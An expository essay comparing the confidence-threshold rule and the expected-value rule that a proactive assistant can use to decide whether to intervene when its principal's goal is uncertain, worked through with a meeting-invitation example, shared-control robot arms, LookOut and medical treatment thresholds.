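# When an Assistant Should Intervene Without Knowing Its Principal's Goal

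## What the assistant must decide without knowing the goal

Proactive assistance is help that a computer system gives before anyone asks for it. The system is the *assistant*, and the person it serves is the *principal*. The assistant can observe behaviour such as what the principal types, which messages stay open and where a hand is moving, but not the goal behind it. It has to infer the goal and then decide whether to step in, even though the inference may be wrong. The harm from a wrong guess ranges from a second's distraction to a sent email that nobody can recall.

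Designers have two broad ways of making that decision. The assistant can act once the most probable goal is probable enough, or it can consider how much intervening would help or harm under each possible goal and weigh each result by that goal's probability. Both methods often lead to the same action. When they differ, an assistant that acts on the most probable goal can do serious damage even if most of its guesses are right.

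### Where the problem comes from

Email was the first everyday setting for this problem. In the 1990s Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab built Maxims, an agent for the mail program Eudora that could assign priorities to messages. MIT News described agents of this kind as programs that watch a user, detect patterns and then automate them. LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook from late in the decade, estimated from the text of a message whether its reader wanted to schedule an appointment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz used LookOut to illustrate two problems with such agents. They guessed badly about what users wanted, and their designers gave too little thought to what users stood to gain or lose when an agent acted on a guess. A better classifier would fix only the first problem.

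The same problem arises in shared control, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot supplies part of the movement. The robot has to predict which object the person is reaching for, but the first few centimetres of a reach fit several objects equally well. Words can be just as ambiguous. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a simulated assistant that helps a human principal in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. When the principal says "Can you pass me the red key?" and several keys are red, the assistant infers which one the principal means from the principal's actions so far.

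Language-model agents can do more unasked than earlier assistants could. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use idle computing time to start work the user never requested. In one of its simulated scenarios, the agent prepares a flight rebooking overnight and asks for approval in the morning. LookOut's mistakes mostly put an unwanted question or calendar window on the screen, but an agent that can send messages, spend money and edit files can make mistakes with lasting effects.

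### Goals, evidence and probabilities

An *intervention* is any step the assistant takes unasked that changes what the principal sees, does or gets. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a timer to mark the boundary. A timer set by the user goes off unprompted, but it isn't an intervention because the user has already fixed when it will ring and why, so the system has nothing left to decide. Choosing the wording of a reply that the principal requested isn't an intervention either, but opening a calendar that nobody mentioned is. The assistant has a decision to make only if it could also do nothing. Doing nothing commits it to little, because it can still step in a minute later.

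The *hidden variable* is the unobserved fact on which the right intervention depends. It is usually the principal's goal, but it can also be a false belief or a need for help. For example, if a principal is packing for a Thursday flight that actually leaves on Wednesday, her goal is clear, but the assistant may not know whether she has the right date. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates two such facts separately, whether the user needs help and whether the user would accept it if offered.

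This list excludes permission. Tang and colleagues insist that an assistant must verify permission rather than infer it from behaviour, because a principal who would probably agree has not yet given permission.

All of this assumes that the user has a preference to discover, which is not always true. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, point out that the user of a home assistant may have no fixed preference between two actions. In that case, more observation will not reveal one.

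Where there is a fact to find, the assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal, the *prior*, and revises it as evidence comes in. The revised probabilities form the *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives the revision in one line:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal, $e$ is the evidence, $P(g)$ is the prior, and $P(e \mid g)$ is the probability of the evidence if $g$ is the goal. The denominator sums over all the goals so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

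Suppose a principal is replying to an invitation, which she may want to decline or accept. Her past behaviour suggests a 30% chance that she will decline. She begins her reply with "Unfortunately". If people who mean to decline open that way 60% of the time, and people who mean to attend do so 10% of the time, perhaps to apologise for arriving late, then the joint probability of this opening and declining is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and that of this opening and attending is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. That one word therefore raises the probability that she will decline from 30% to 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to estimate figures like the 60% and the 10%, which depend on how this particular person behaves.

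A *point estimate* is a single value taken from the posterior. In the example it is the most probable goal, "decline". It would be "decline" whether the posterior gave that goal 51% or 99%, and it doesn't show which other goals remain possible. Even the whole posterior doesn't show what evidence it rests on. An and colleagues note that the same probability can come from a long record of one person's choices or from the habits of other people. They would let the assistant act in the first case but only make a suggestion in the second.

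### Two rules

Under the *confidence-threshold rule*, the assistant acts on the point estimate once its probability passes a fixed level τ. Under the *expected-value rule*, the assistant compares all its options, including doing nothing, and takes the one with the highest average payoff across all goals, weighted by their probability.

Both rules are in use. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the threshold rule for robots is to select the highest-ranked prediction of what the person is doing and act on it only if its confidence is at least τ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a version of the expected-value rule, in which the assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over every goal that is still possible.

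The threshold rule needs only τ, the top goal and that goal's probability. The expected-value rule needs the probability of every goal and a payoff for each combination of option and goal. Someone has to supply those payoffs and can get them wrong.

### A reply to a meeting invitation

A single example can be used to compare the rules. A principal is drafting a reply to a meeting invitation. She wants to decline, postpone the meeting or accept, and the assistant does not know which. It assigns probability *p* to declining and splits the remainder 60:40 between postponing and accepting. If *p* is 72%, postponing has a probability of 16.8% and accepting 11.2%.

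The assistant can send a refusal in her name, open her calendar beside the draft, or do nothing. She has authorised all three. The table gives each option's payoff under each goal, relative to doing nothing.

| | She wants to decline | She wants to postpone | She wants to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | *p* | 0.6 × (1 − *p*) | 0.4 × (1 − *p*) |
| Send a refusal | +4 | −20 | −40 |
| Open the calendar | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
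| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented and their unit is arbitrary, so only their relative sizes matter, but there is a plausible rationale for them. A correct refusal saves the principal a minute of writing. If she wanted to postpone, she has to write to the organiser to withdraw the refusal and propose another date. If she wanted to accept, the organiser may have given her place to someone else by the time she notices. The calendar is useful to anyone looking for a free slot or checking for a clash, and a slight nuisance to someone who only wants to say no.

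Given the same evidence about the goal, refusing is therefore much riskier than opening the calendar. A wrong refusal does five or ten times as much harm as a right one does good, while wrongly opening the calendar does a ninth as much harm as usefully opening it does good.

The payoffs have to cover everything the principal cares about, including the interruption itself and its effect on her trust in the assistant. Oh and colleagues ran a scenario-based study with 30 participants, whose trust fell sharply after a single intervention that did not match how much autonomy they wanted the agent to have, even when the task came out correctly. The study is small and used described situations, but it gives reason to doubt a payoff table that scores only whether the task was done.

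### Spurious and unjustified interventions

"The assistant was wrong to step in" can mean two things. An intervention is *spurious* if it leaves the principal no better off, given her actual goal, than if the assistant had left her alone. It is *unjustified* if its expected value was negative given the evidence the assistant had at the time. Judging whether an intervention was unjustified doesn't require knowing the true goal, which often becomes clear only afterwards.

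Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the principal wants to decline. Opening the calendar is then equally likely to lose 0.2 or gain 1.8, so it is worth doing. The principal does want to decline, so she closes the calendar and finishes her refusal. The intervention was spurious because she didn't need the calendar, but it was justified given the odds.

Suppose the assistant instead sends the refusal on the same evidence. It is equally likely to gain 4 or lose at least 20, so sending the refusal is unjustified by a wide margin. But if she did want to decline, she finds the job done and has nothing to complain about. A log of complaints would then include the calendar case but miss the refusal, even though the refusal is the one that needs fixing.

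A good assistant will therefore produce spurious interventions at a steady rate. If it opens calendars when it estimates a 50% chance that the principal wants them, and that estimate is accurate, half of them will be unwelcome, and it should still go on opening them. The number of spurious interventions measures how much the principal has put up with, but it cannot by itself show that the assistant decided badly.

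Moral philosophers have argued over a very similar pair of standards. Mason, in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, quotes a case from Frank Jackson in which a physician, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. Given the facts, the right drug is B or C, but her evidence supports A, even though she knows that one of the others would do better. The designer of an assistant doesn't have to settle which standard determines what Jill ought to do. Only the evidence is available at the moment of choice, so only the evidence-based standard can guide the assistant, though the fact-based standard is still needed for adding up the harm.

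Decision analysts consider this distinction basic. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, cite Ward Edwards's view that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The stakes are easy to overlook. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) warns against judging decisions by results, but then describes the correct decision in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. A 51% chance of winning is a poor reason to risk a large stack for a small pot. An assistant makes the same mistake if it sends a refusal because its principal most likely wants to decline.

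People outside the profession routinely confuse the quality of a decision with its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated his decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were identical. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

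These participants judged doctors and patients, and the bias may differ in size when people judge software. Baron and Hershey also allow that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and a principal almost never sees her assistant's posterior. If the assistant keeps opening the calendar at the wrong moment, she has good reason to suspect that its probabilities are wrong. A single bad guess is weak evidence, and her rating of it will mostly reflect whether she happened to want the help. To judge whether an intervention was justified, an evaluator needs a record of the probabilities and payoffs the assistant acted on.

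## Acting once the most probable goal is probable enough

An assistant that follows the confidence-threshold rule repeats four steps.

1. Compute the probability of every goal, given the evidence so far.
2. Pick the most probable goal, written ĝ.
3. Compare its probability with τ. If it is lower, do nothing and return to step 1 when new evidence arrives.
4. Otherwise, take the action that would be best if ĝ were certain.

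In symbols, with $a^*(g)$ as the best action for a known goal $g$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a^*(\hat g) & \text{if } P(\hat g \mid e) \ge \tau \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After the principal types "Unfortunately", the probability that she wants to decline is 72%, so an assistant with a threshold of τ = 0.8 waits. If her next words raise the probability to 81%, the assistant sends the refusal, just as it would at 100%.

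Most work on shared control follows this pattern, which Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call "predict-then-act" in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*.

### Takeover and blending

In the crudest version, the robot takes over completely when the user commands it to or, as in the rule above, when the top goal's probability crosses a threshold. Javdani and colleagues report that such systems accomplish the task well but users often prefer to keep more control.

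Blending hands over control gradually. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, write the robot's next position as

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,P$$

where *U* is the position the user's input asks for, *P* is the position the robot predicts for the most probable goal, and α, between 0 and 1, depends on the robot's confidence. Takeover is then the special case in which α jumps from 0 to 1. The same pair developed the idea further in Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*.

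Recent systems still use this design. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), α rises with confidence in a single inferred goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines blending with a threshold. The robot gains no extra authority until the probability of its top goal reaches 60%. The confidence term then rises linearly, reaching half its maximum at 80%. The robot multiplies this term by a second one, which grows as the arm nears the inferred goal. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over entirely, and the published formula sets no minimum confidence for that.

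Blending averages the user's action with the robot's, and the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, the blend may go straight into it. Javdani and colleagues count this among the method's main drawbacks, because nobody evaluates the combined action before the robot executes it. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people completed 10% of trials with a constant half-and-half blend and 83% when steering alone.

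Blending also requires actions that can be taken partway, as when a robot moves an arm 70% of the way its prediction suggests. An email assistant has to either send a refusal or not send it.

### Different measures of confidence

The probability of the top goal is the most direct measure of confidence, but designers also use others, such as the margin between the goals' probabilities. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) plots assistance for two goals against the higher probability minus the lower. This margin is 0.6 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0 when they are equal.

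With three or more goals, the score should be the highest probability minus the second highest, rather than minus the lowest. Subtracting the lowest gives 0.44 for a posterior of 48%, 48% and 4%, and 0.40 for one of 60%, 20% and 20%, even though the top two goals are tied in the first and the second has a clear leader. Subtracting the second highest gives 0 and 0.40.

Distance can replace probability altogether. Dragan and Srinivasa define confidence as

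$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. This is easy to compute, but a hand often passes close to one object on its way to another. The robot's own movement also shortens *d*, so its confidence can rise without any new evidence from the user. Javdani and colleagues avoid a similar loop in their goal predictor by counting only the user's inputs as evidence and leaving out the robot's actions.

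### Acting on an average

Some hidden variables are amounts, such as how much warning a principal needs before a meeting. No single value then has a useful probability, so the natural counterpart of the threshold rule is to act on the posterior mean once its error is small enough.

Suppose a principal needs either 8 or 12 minutes to pack up and walk to a meeting, with equal probability. The mean is 10 minutes and the standard deviation is 2, a level of uncertainty most designers would accept. Each minute she arrives early adds 1 unit to her loss, and each minute she arrives late adds 10. This loss is *convex*, meaning its graph never bends downwards.

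An assistant that uses only the mean reminds her 10 minutes ahead and calculates a loss of zero. But she arrives 2 minutes early half the time, for a loss of 2, and 2 minutes late the other half, for a loss of 20, so the average loss is 11. A reminder 12 minutes ahead would give a loss of 4 half the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 2.

The mean causes two separate errors here. It leads to the wrong reminder time, because lateness costs more than earliness, and it makes the chosen time look harmless. The second error is the more general one. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is at least as large as the loss at the average:

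$$E[L(x)] \ge L(E[x])$$

If the loss were the square of the error in minutes, 10 minutes would be the best choice, but the assistant would expect a loss of 0 when the true average loss was 4. This underestimate matters when the assistant is deciding whether to intervene at all.

### What speaks for the rule

The threshold rule needs no table of payoffs, only a list of which action suits each goal.

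This method also takes little computation. Once the assistant has computed the posterior, it only has to find the most probable goal and compare that goal's probability with the threshold. Javdani and colleagues, who argue for a different method, attribute the popularity of blending to its simplicity, its low computing requirements and its record of working in practice.

Finally, the threshold rule gives an auditor one number to check against a log of guesses and outcomes. If the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, so that goals it considers 80% likely are right 80% of the time, then with τ = 0.8 no more than a fifth of its interventions will rest on a wrong guess about the goal. This doesn't limit how much harm those wrong guesses cause.

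### When a threshold is exactly right

For some problems, no rule does better than acting once the most probable goal is probable enough. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input, and derived the best rule for declining. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state this rule for a system whose loss is 0 for a right label, 1 for a wrong label and a fixed *c*, below 0.5, for declining.

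The derivation is short. If the top label has probability $p_{\max}$, the expected cost of giving it is $1 - p_{\max}$, and the cost of declining is *c*. The system should therefore give the label when

$$p_{\max} > 1 - c$$

This is the confidence-threshold rule with τ = 1 − *c*. The system only has to identify the most probable label and check whether its probability passes the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that when *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8.

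A designer who sets τ = 0.8 is thus assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a wrong label does four times as much harm as a right label does good. Compared with declining, a right label reduces the loss by 0.2 and a wrong one increases it by 0.8.

Chow's result assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, that declining is the only alternative to giving a label, and that declining carries a fixed penalty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets that penalty vary with the input, so the right threshold varies too.

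The probabilities also have to be correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and reports that using a separate threshold for each class gives better results on remote-sensing images. A confidence threshold also doesn't cover every reason to decline. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguous inputs, which fit several labels, from novel ones, which are unlike the training data. A model may be confident but wrong about a novel input, and the usual remedy is a separate filter that checks each input before it reaches the model.

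### The threshold rule and the meeting invitation

The meeting invitation case does not meet several of Chow's conditions. The table uses the payoffs given earlier to compare the threshold rule at τ = 0.8 with the best available option.

| Probability of declining | Action under the threshold rule | Expected value | Best option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Do nothing | 0 | Open the calendar | +0.8 |
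| 0.85 | Send a refusal | −0.8 | Open the calendar | +0.1 |
| 0.95 | Send a refusal | +2.4 | Send a refusal | +2.4 |

At 0.5 the assistant gives up 0.8 by waiting. At 0.85 its guess about the goal is right 85% of the time, but it sends a refusal that does harm on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.09 × 20 − 0.06 × 40 = −0.8). It chooses well only at 0.95. The failures have four causes, and the table doesn't show the last one.

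A single threshold does not suit actions with different stakes. A threshold of 0.8 is right when a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good, but for a wrong refusal the ratio is five or ten. Raising τ to 0.9 would prevent the bad refusal at 0.85, but it would be far too strict for the calendar, where a wrong guess does little harm. The designer could give each action its own threshold, though choosing those thresholds sensibly requires estimating the payoffs, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

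The threshold rule ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other goals. If declining has a probability of 0.85 and postponing has the other 0.15, sending the refusal is worth +0.4. If accepting has the other 0.15 instead, sending it is worth −2.6. The rule gives the same answer in both cases because the top goal and its probability are the same. Sending a refusal becomes better than doing nothing when the probability of declining passes about 83% in the first case and 91% in the second, so even a τ tuned for refusals alone would sometimes be wrong.

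**Help that serves several goals.** With τ = 0.8 and the 60:40 split, the assistant never opens the calendar. Even if it rules out declining, postponing has a probability of only 60%, although opening the calendar would be worth 1.8 under either remaining goal. A defender of the rule could merge the two into a single goal, "wants to see her calendar". The merged goal reaches τ when the probability of declining is 20% or less, but at 50% it falls short, and the assistant still forgoes an expected value of 0.8.

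The same thing happens with robot arms. Javdani and colleagues describe a robot hand with two objects ahead of it. Moving forward helps with either, even when the two are equally probable. In their later study of a feeding task, the robot could turn the fork and bring it towards the plate before anyone knew which bite the user wanted, and users said this early help was the most useful part. The advantage disappears when the hand is directly between two objects, because no movement helps with both and the robot has to wait for better evidence under either rule.

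An assistant should also consider whether the principal would succeed alone, because the probability of a goal doesn't show how much help she needs to reach it. If she has finished typing a refusal and is moving the cursor to "Send", the assistant can be nearly certain of her goal, but sending the message for her saves about a second.

Dragan and Srinivasa ran an experiment in which eight students steered a robot arm to grasp one of two objects. The experimenters controlled whether the robot predicted the right object and whether the object was easy to reach. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off before full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took full control once its confidence passed a threshold. When the prediction was right, every participant was faster with the aggressive mode if the object was hard to reach, but the two modes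 took about the same time if it was easy to reach.

They estimated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure is rough, since the study had only eight participants. It also depends on the seconds saved and lost on these particular tasks, so a designer could not use it as τ for another task. In their 2013 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in the user as well as in itself.

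Help can also be worse than none when the assistant knows the goal but carries it out badly. Du and colleagues had 12 people use a small robot arm to move and stack blocks, with 48 trials for each method of control. When the robot's authority depended mainly on its confidence about what the person wanted, people completed 44% of trials, about half the rate they achieved with no assistance. The researchers call this over-helping. They then estimated the robot's ability by sampling several possible movements and measuring how much these disagreed and how unsteady they were. When the robot's authority depended on its confidence about the goal multiplied by its confidence in its own ability, the success rate rose to 92%.

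Manual control always came first in this study, so practice may explain some of the difference between 83% and 92%. It cannot explain the fall to 44%, because participants had more practice by then.

### Why a probability does not settle timing

An assistant can be right about the hidden variable and have a useful intervention ready, but still act too late. *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetrys* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) examines assistants that warn people whose plans will fail for lack of information. The hidden variable here is whether the person's current plan will fail.

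Their example is a kitchen with an oven on each side of a dividing wall. A person wants to switch on an oven, and either will do. Only the assistant knows that oil has spilled in front of the right-hand one. The wall's one door lets people through only from left to right. Until the person reaches the door, the assistant cannot tell which oven they are heading for. Once they go through, failure becomes more likely than success, and a threshold assistant warns them about the oil. The warning prevents a fall, but the plan still fails because the person can no longer reach the left-hand oven.

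Caglar and Sreedharan propose comparing the cost of a warning now, $c_E$, with the expected cost of waiting one more step:

$$\hat C_{\text{wait}} = P_F \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, C(s')$$

$P_F$ is the probability that the person is following a failing plan, *s* is the current state, and *s′* is a possible next state. If the goal can't be reached from *s′*, the cost $C(s')$ is $c_f$, the cost of failure. Otherwise it is $c_E$, assuming the assistant gives the warning at that point. The assistant warns now if waiting has a higher cost than warning.

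Suppose a warning carries a penalty of 1, failure carries a penalty of 10, and $P_F$ is 40%. If the person is still several steps from the door, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than the penalty of 1 for warning now, so the assistant waits. If a person with a failing plan would go through the door on the next step, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the assistant warns at once. The probability of failure is the same in both positions, but a warning one step later would still help only in the first.

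Both methods were tested on four standard planning problems with simulated users, whose knowledge of the task had parts deleted at random. With an optimal planner, the assistant that relied on probability alone warned too late in 72% to 96% of cases, depending on the problem. The cost-based assistant was never too late, but its computation took an average of between 77 seconds and 30 minutes per problem, compared with 3 to 17 seconds for the simpler method.

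The experiment is weaker evidence for the cost-based method than those figures suggest. The results include no count of unnecessary warnings, and an assistant that warned everyone at the outset would also never have been late. The cost of failure was set at twice that of a warning, and with that ratio the published formula cannot favour a warning until $P_F$ exceeds 50%, which is also when the simpler assistant acts. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the cost-based assistant warned so much earlier. The kitchen example doesn't depend on these results, because the person is already on the wrong side of the door by the time failure is more likely than not.

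## Acting when the expected value is positive

Consider a single intervention and a principal who either has the goal it serves or does not. The assistant can act or do nothing in each situation, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the principal. With A for acting, G for having the goal and ¬ for "not", the four utilities are:

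| | She has the goal | She does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| Do nothing | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

If *p* is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Both expected values are straight lines when plotted against *p*. Doing nothing is better at *p* = 0, where the help is certainly unwanted, and acting is better at *p* = 1. The lines therefore cross in between, at the break-even probability *p\**.

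To find the crossing, let *B* = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G) be the gain from acting when the goal is present, and *C* = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G) the loss from acting when it is absent. Subtracting the second line from the first gives *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is zero when

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The assistant should act when *p* is above *p\** and do nothing when it is below.

In the meeting example, opening the calendar gains 1.8 if the principal wants to postpone or accept and loses 0.2 if she wants to decline. The break-even probability is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so a 10% chance that the calendar is useful is enough. Sending a refusal gains 4 if she wants to decline. If she doesn't, it loses 28 on average (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40), so the break-even probability is 28 / 32 = 0.875.

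The threshold *p\** depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, so an assistant handling trivial matters can have the same threshold as one handling grave matters.

### How LookOut used the rule

Whenever a user opened a message or returned to one, LookOut's text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. If that probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit. If the probability was moderate, LookOut could ask the user first.

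LookOut came with default utilities, from which it calculated its thresholds. Users could enter their own utilities instead or set the thresholds directly.

Horvitz also describes how the threshold should change with the user's circumstances. The utilities below are invented, but the changes go in the directions he gives.

| Situation | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) | *p\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
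| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Absorbed in another task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Larger screen | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| In a hurry | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.20 |

An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the screen has room for it. Going without useful help is worse when the user is in a hurry. If there is a 40% chance that the user wants the calendar, the assistant should open it unless the user is concentrating on something else.

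The effect of hurry is less clear than it appears in the table. A hurried user may also be less patient with a window she has to close. If hurry doubles both the gain from wanted help and the loss from unwanted help, *p\** does not change. An assistant that detects hurry from fast typing still has to know which utilities have changed.

Designers can lower *p\** by making mistakes less harmful, even without improving the classifier. When LookOut couldn't identify a specific day and time, it opened the most relevant week instead of guessing. If it asked a question and got no answer, it apologised and disappeared.

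### The treatment threshold in medicine

Physicians had a version of this rule more than twenty years before LookOut. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a model for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, set out its assumptions. The patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and treating someone who doesn't have the illness carries a cost, such as the risk of complications. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the probability of illness above which the physician should treat as

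$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating one who isn't. With *H* in place of *C*, this is the same formula as the one for *p\**.

In Pauker and Kassirer's model, treatment also harms patients who are ill, though they gain more than they lose. Interruptions often work the same way. Suppose an intervention harms the principal by *k* whether or not she wants it, and also gives her a benefit of *v* if she does. Then *B* = *v* − *k* and *C* = *k*, and the break-even probability is *k* / *v*. The calendar causes everyone a nuisance of 0.2 and gives anyone who needs it a benefit of 2, so the break-even probability is again 0.1.

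Clinicians were meant to fix each threshold in advance. According to *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, they could calculate it before seeing patients, using costs and benefits estimated from the general population. LookOut's users could adjust their thresholds, and in Horvitz's account the threshold can change from one moment to the next.

The model also requires the probabilities and the utilities to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how easily analysts break this condition when they define a disease by the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. They then count the risk of that event twice, once as the probability of disease and again as part of the outcome.

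A designer can make the same mistake with an assistant. Suppose the hidden variable is whether the principal would benefit from help. There is a 50% chance that she would, and help that benefits her is worth 2, so the expected gain is 1. If the designer reduces the payoff to 1 because the principal may not benefit, and then multiplies by 50%, the result is 0.5, and the assistant will hold back too often.

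### Several goals and several interventions

With many goals and many possible interventions, the assistant chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_g P(g \mid e)\,\big[U(a,g) - U(\varnothing,g)\big]$$

where $U(a,g)$ is how well things turn out for the principal if the assistant does *a* and her goal is *g*, and $U(\varnothing,g)$ is how well they turn out if the assistant leaves her alone. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change the ranking of the options, since it is the same for all of them. It does give zero a useful meaning, because a positive total means that the principal can expect to do better than she would unaided.

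Leaving out the baseline makes help look more valuable than it is. If the principal has already typed her refusal, sending it for her saves a second instead of a minute, so the help is worth about 0.07 instead of 4. The break-even probability then rises from 87.5% to 99.8%.

With the 60:40 split between postponing and accepting, the options in the meeting example have these expected values:

| Option | Expected value |
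|---|---|
| Send a refusal | 32*p* − 28 |
| Open the calendar | 1.8 − 2*p* |
| Do nothing | 0 |

Sending the refusal beats doing nothing when *p*, the probability that she wants to decline, is above 0.875. Opening the calendar beats doing nothing when *p* is below 0.9, so at least one of the two actions is always better than doing nothing. Their expected values are equal when *p* is about 0.876, so the assistant should open the calendar below that point and send the refusal above it.

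A positive expected value therefore does not by itself justify an intervention, because another intervention may be worth more. The gap between 0.875 and 0.876 is negligible, but it depends on the payoffs. If opening the calendar were worth +0.5 to someone declining, perhaps because it showed her a clash she could give as her reason, sending would still beat doing nothing when *p* was above 0.875, but it would beat opening the calendar only when *p* was above about 0.895.

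### When the two rules agree

The confidence-threshold rule and the expected-value rule choose the same action at every posterior if there are only two hypotheses, the assistant can offer only one intervention, the stakes *B* and *C* are fixed, and the designer sets τ equal to *p\**. The expected value of acting is then positive exactly when the probability of the goal is above τ.

This equivalence does not always hold when *p\** is below 50%, because the threshold rule acts only on the most probable goal. If there is a 30% chance that the principal needs the calendar, the assistant's best guess is that the principal doesn't need it, so it would not open the calendar even with τ = 0.1. The designer therefore has to compare τ with the probability of the goal that the intervention serves, whether or not that goal is the most probable. LookOut's thresholds worked this way.

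A third goal separates the rules because the probability of the top goal no longer describes the whole posterior. Sending a refusal is worthwhile only when

$$4\,P(\text{decline}) > 20\,P(\text{postpone}) + 40\,P(\text{accept})$$

and no single value of P(decline) marks that boundary.

The threshold rule and the expected-value rule also differ when there is a second intervention, but this is easy to fix if the principal has only two possible goals. Each option's expected value is then a linear function of the probability of one goal, so each option is best over a single range of probabilities or not at all. The designer can replace τ with a list of thresholds, one for each point where the best option changes. With three or more possible goals, the ranges become regions in a higher-dimensional space, which a list of thresholds on one probability can't describe.

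A change in the stakes has a similar effect, because it moves *p\** but not τ. Suppose the invitation comes from a close friend, and the loss from withdrawing a wrong refusal is 6 instead of 28. The break-even probability falls to 6 / 10, or 60%. An assistant that keeps τ at 0.875 will then hold back refusals worth sending.

If only τ is wrong, the damage depends on how wrong it is. Choosing the worse of two options costs

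$$(B + C)\,|p - p^*|$$

and this happens only when *p* falls between τ and *p\**. For refusals, setting τ to 0.85 costs at most 0.8 per decision, while setting it to 0.8 costs up to 2.4. A designer who can estimate the stakes only roughly can therefore still use a threshold in this simple case, provided that a rough estimate puts it near *p\**.

### The payoffs behind a chosen threshold

Horvitz notes that a directly chosen threshold implies an underlying expected-utility model. Chow's rule was one case, with a ratio of four to one behind τ = 0.8. Solving the formula for *p\** the other way round gives the ratio for any threshold:

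$$\frac{C}{B} = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With one intervention and two hypotheses, the ratio is 9 when a user sets τ to 0.9 and 99 when she sets it to 0.99.

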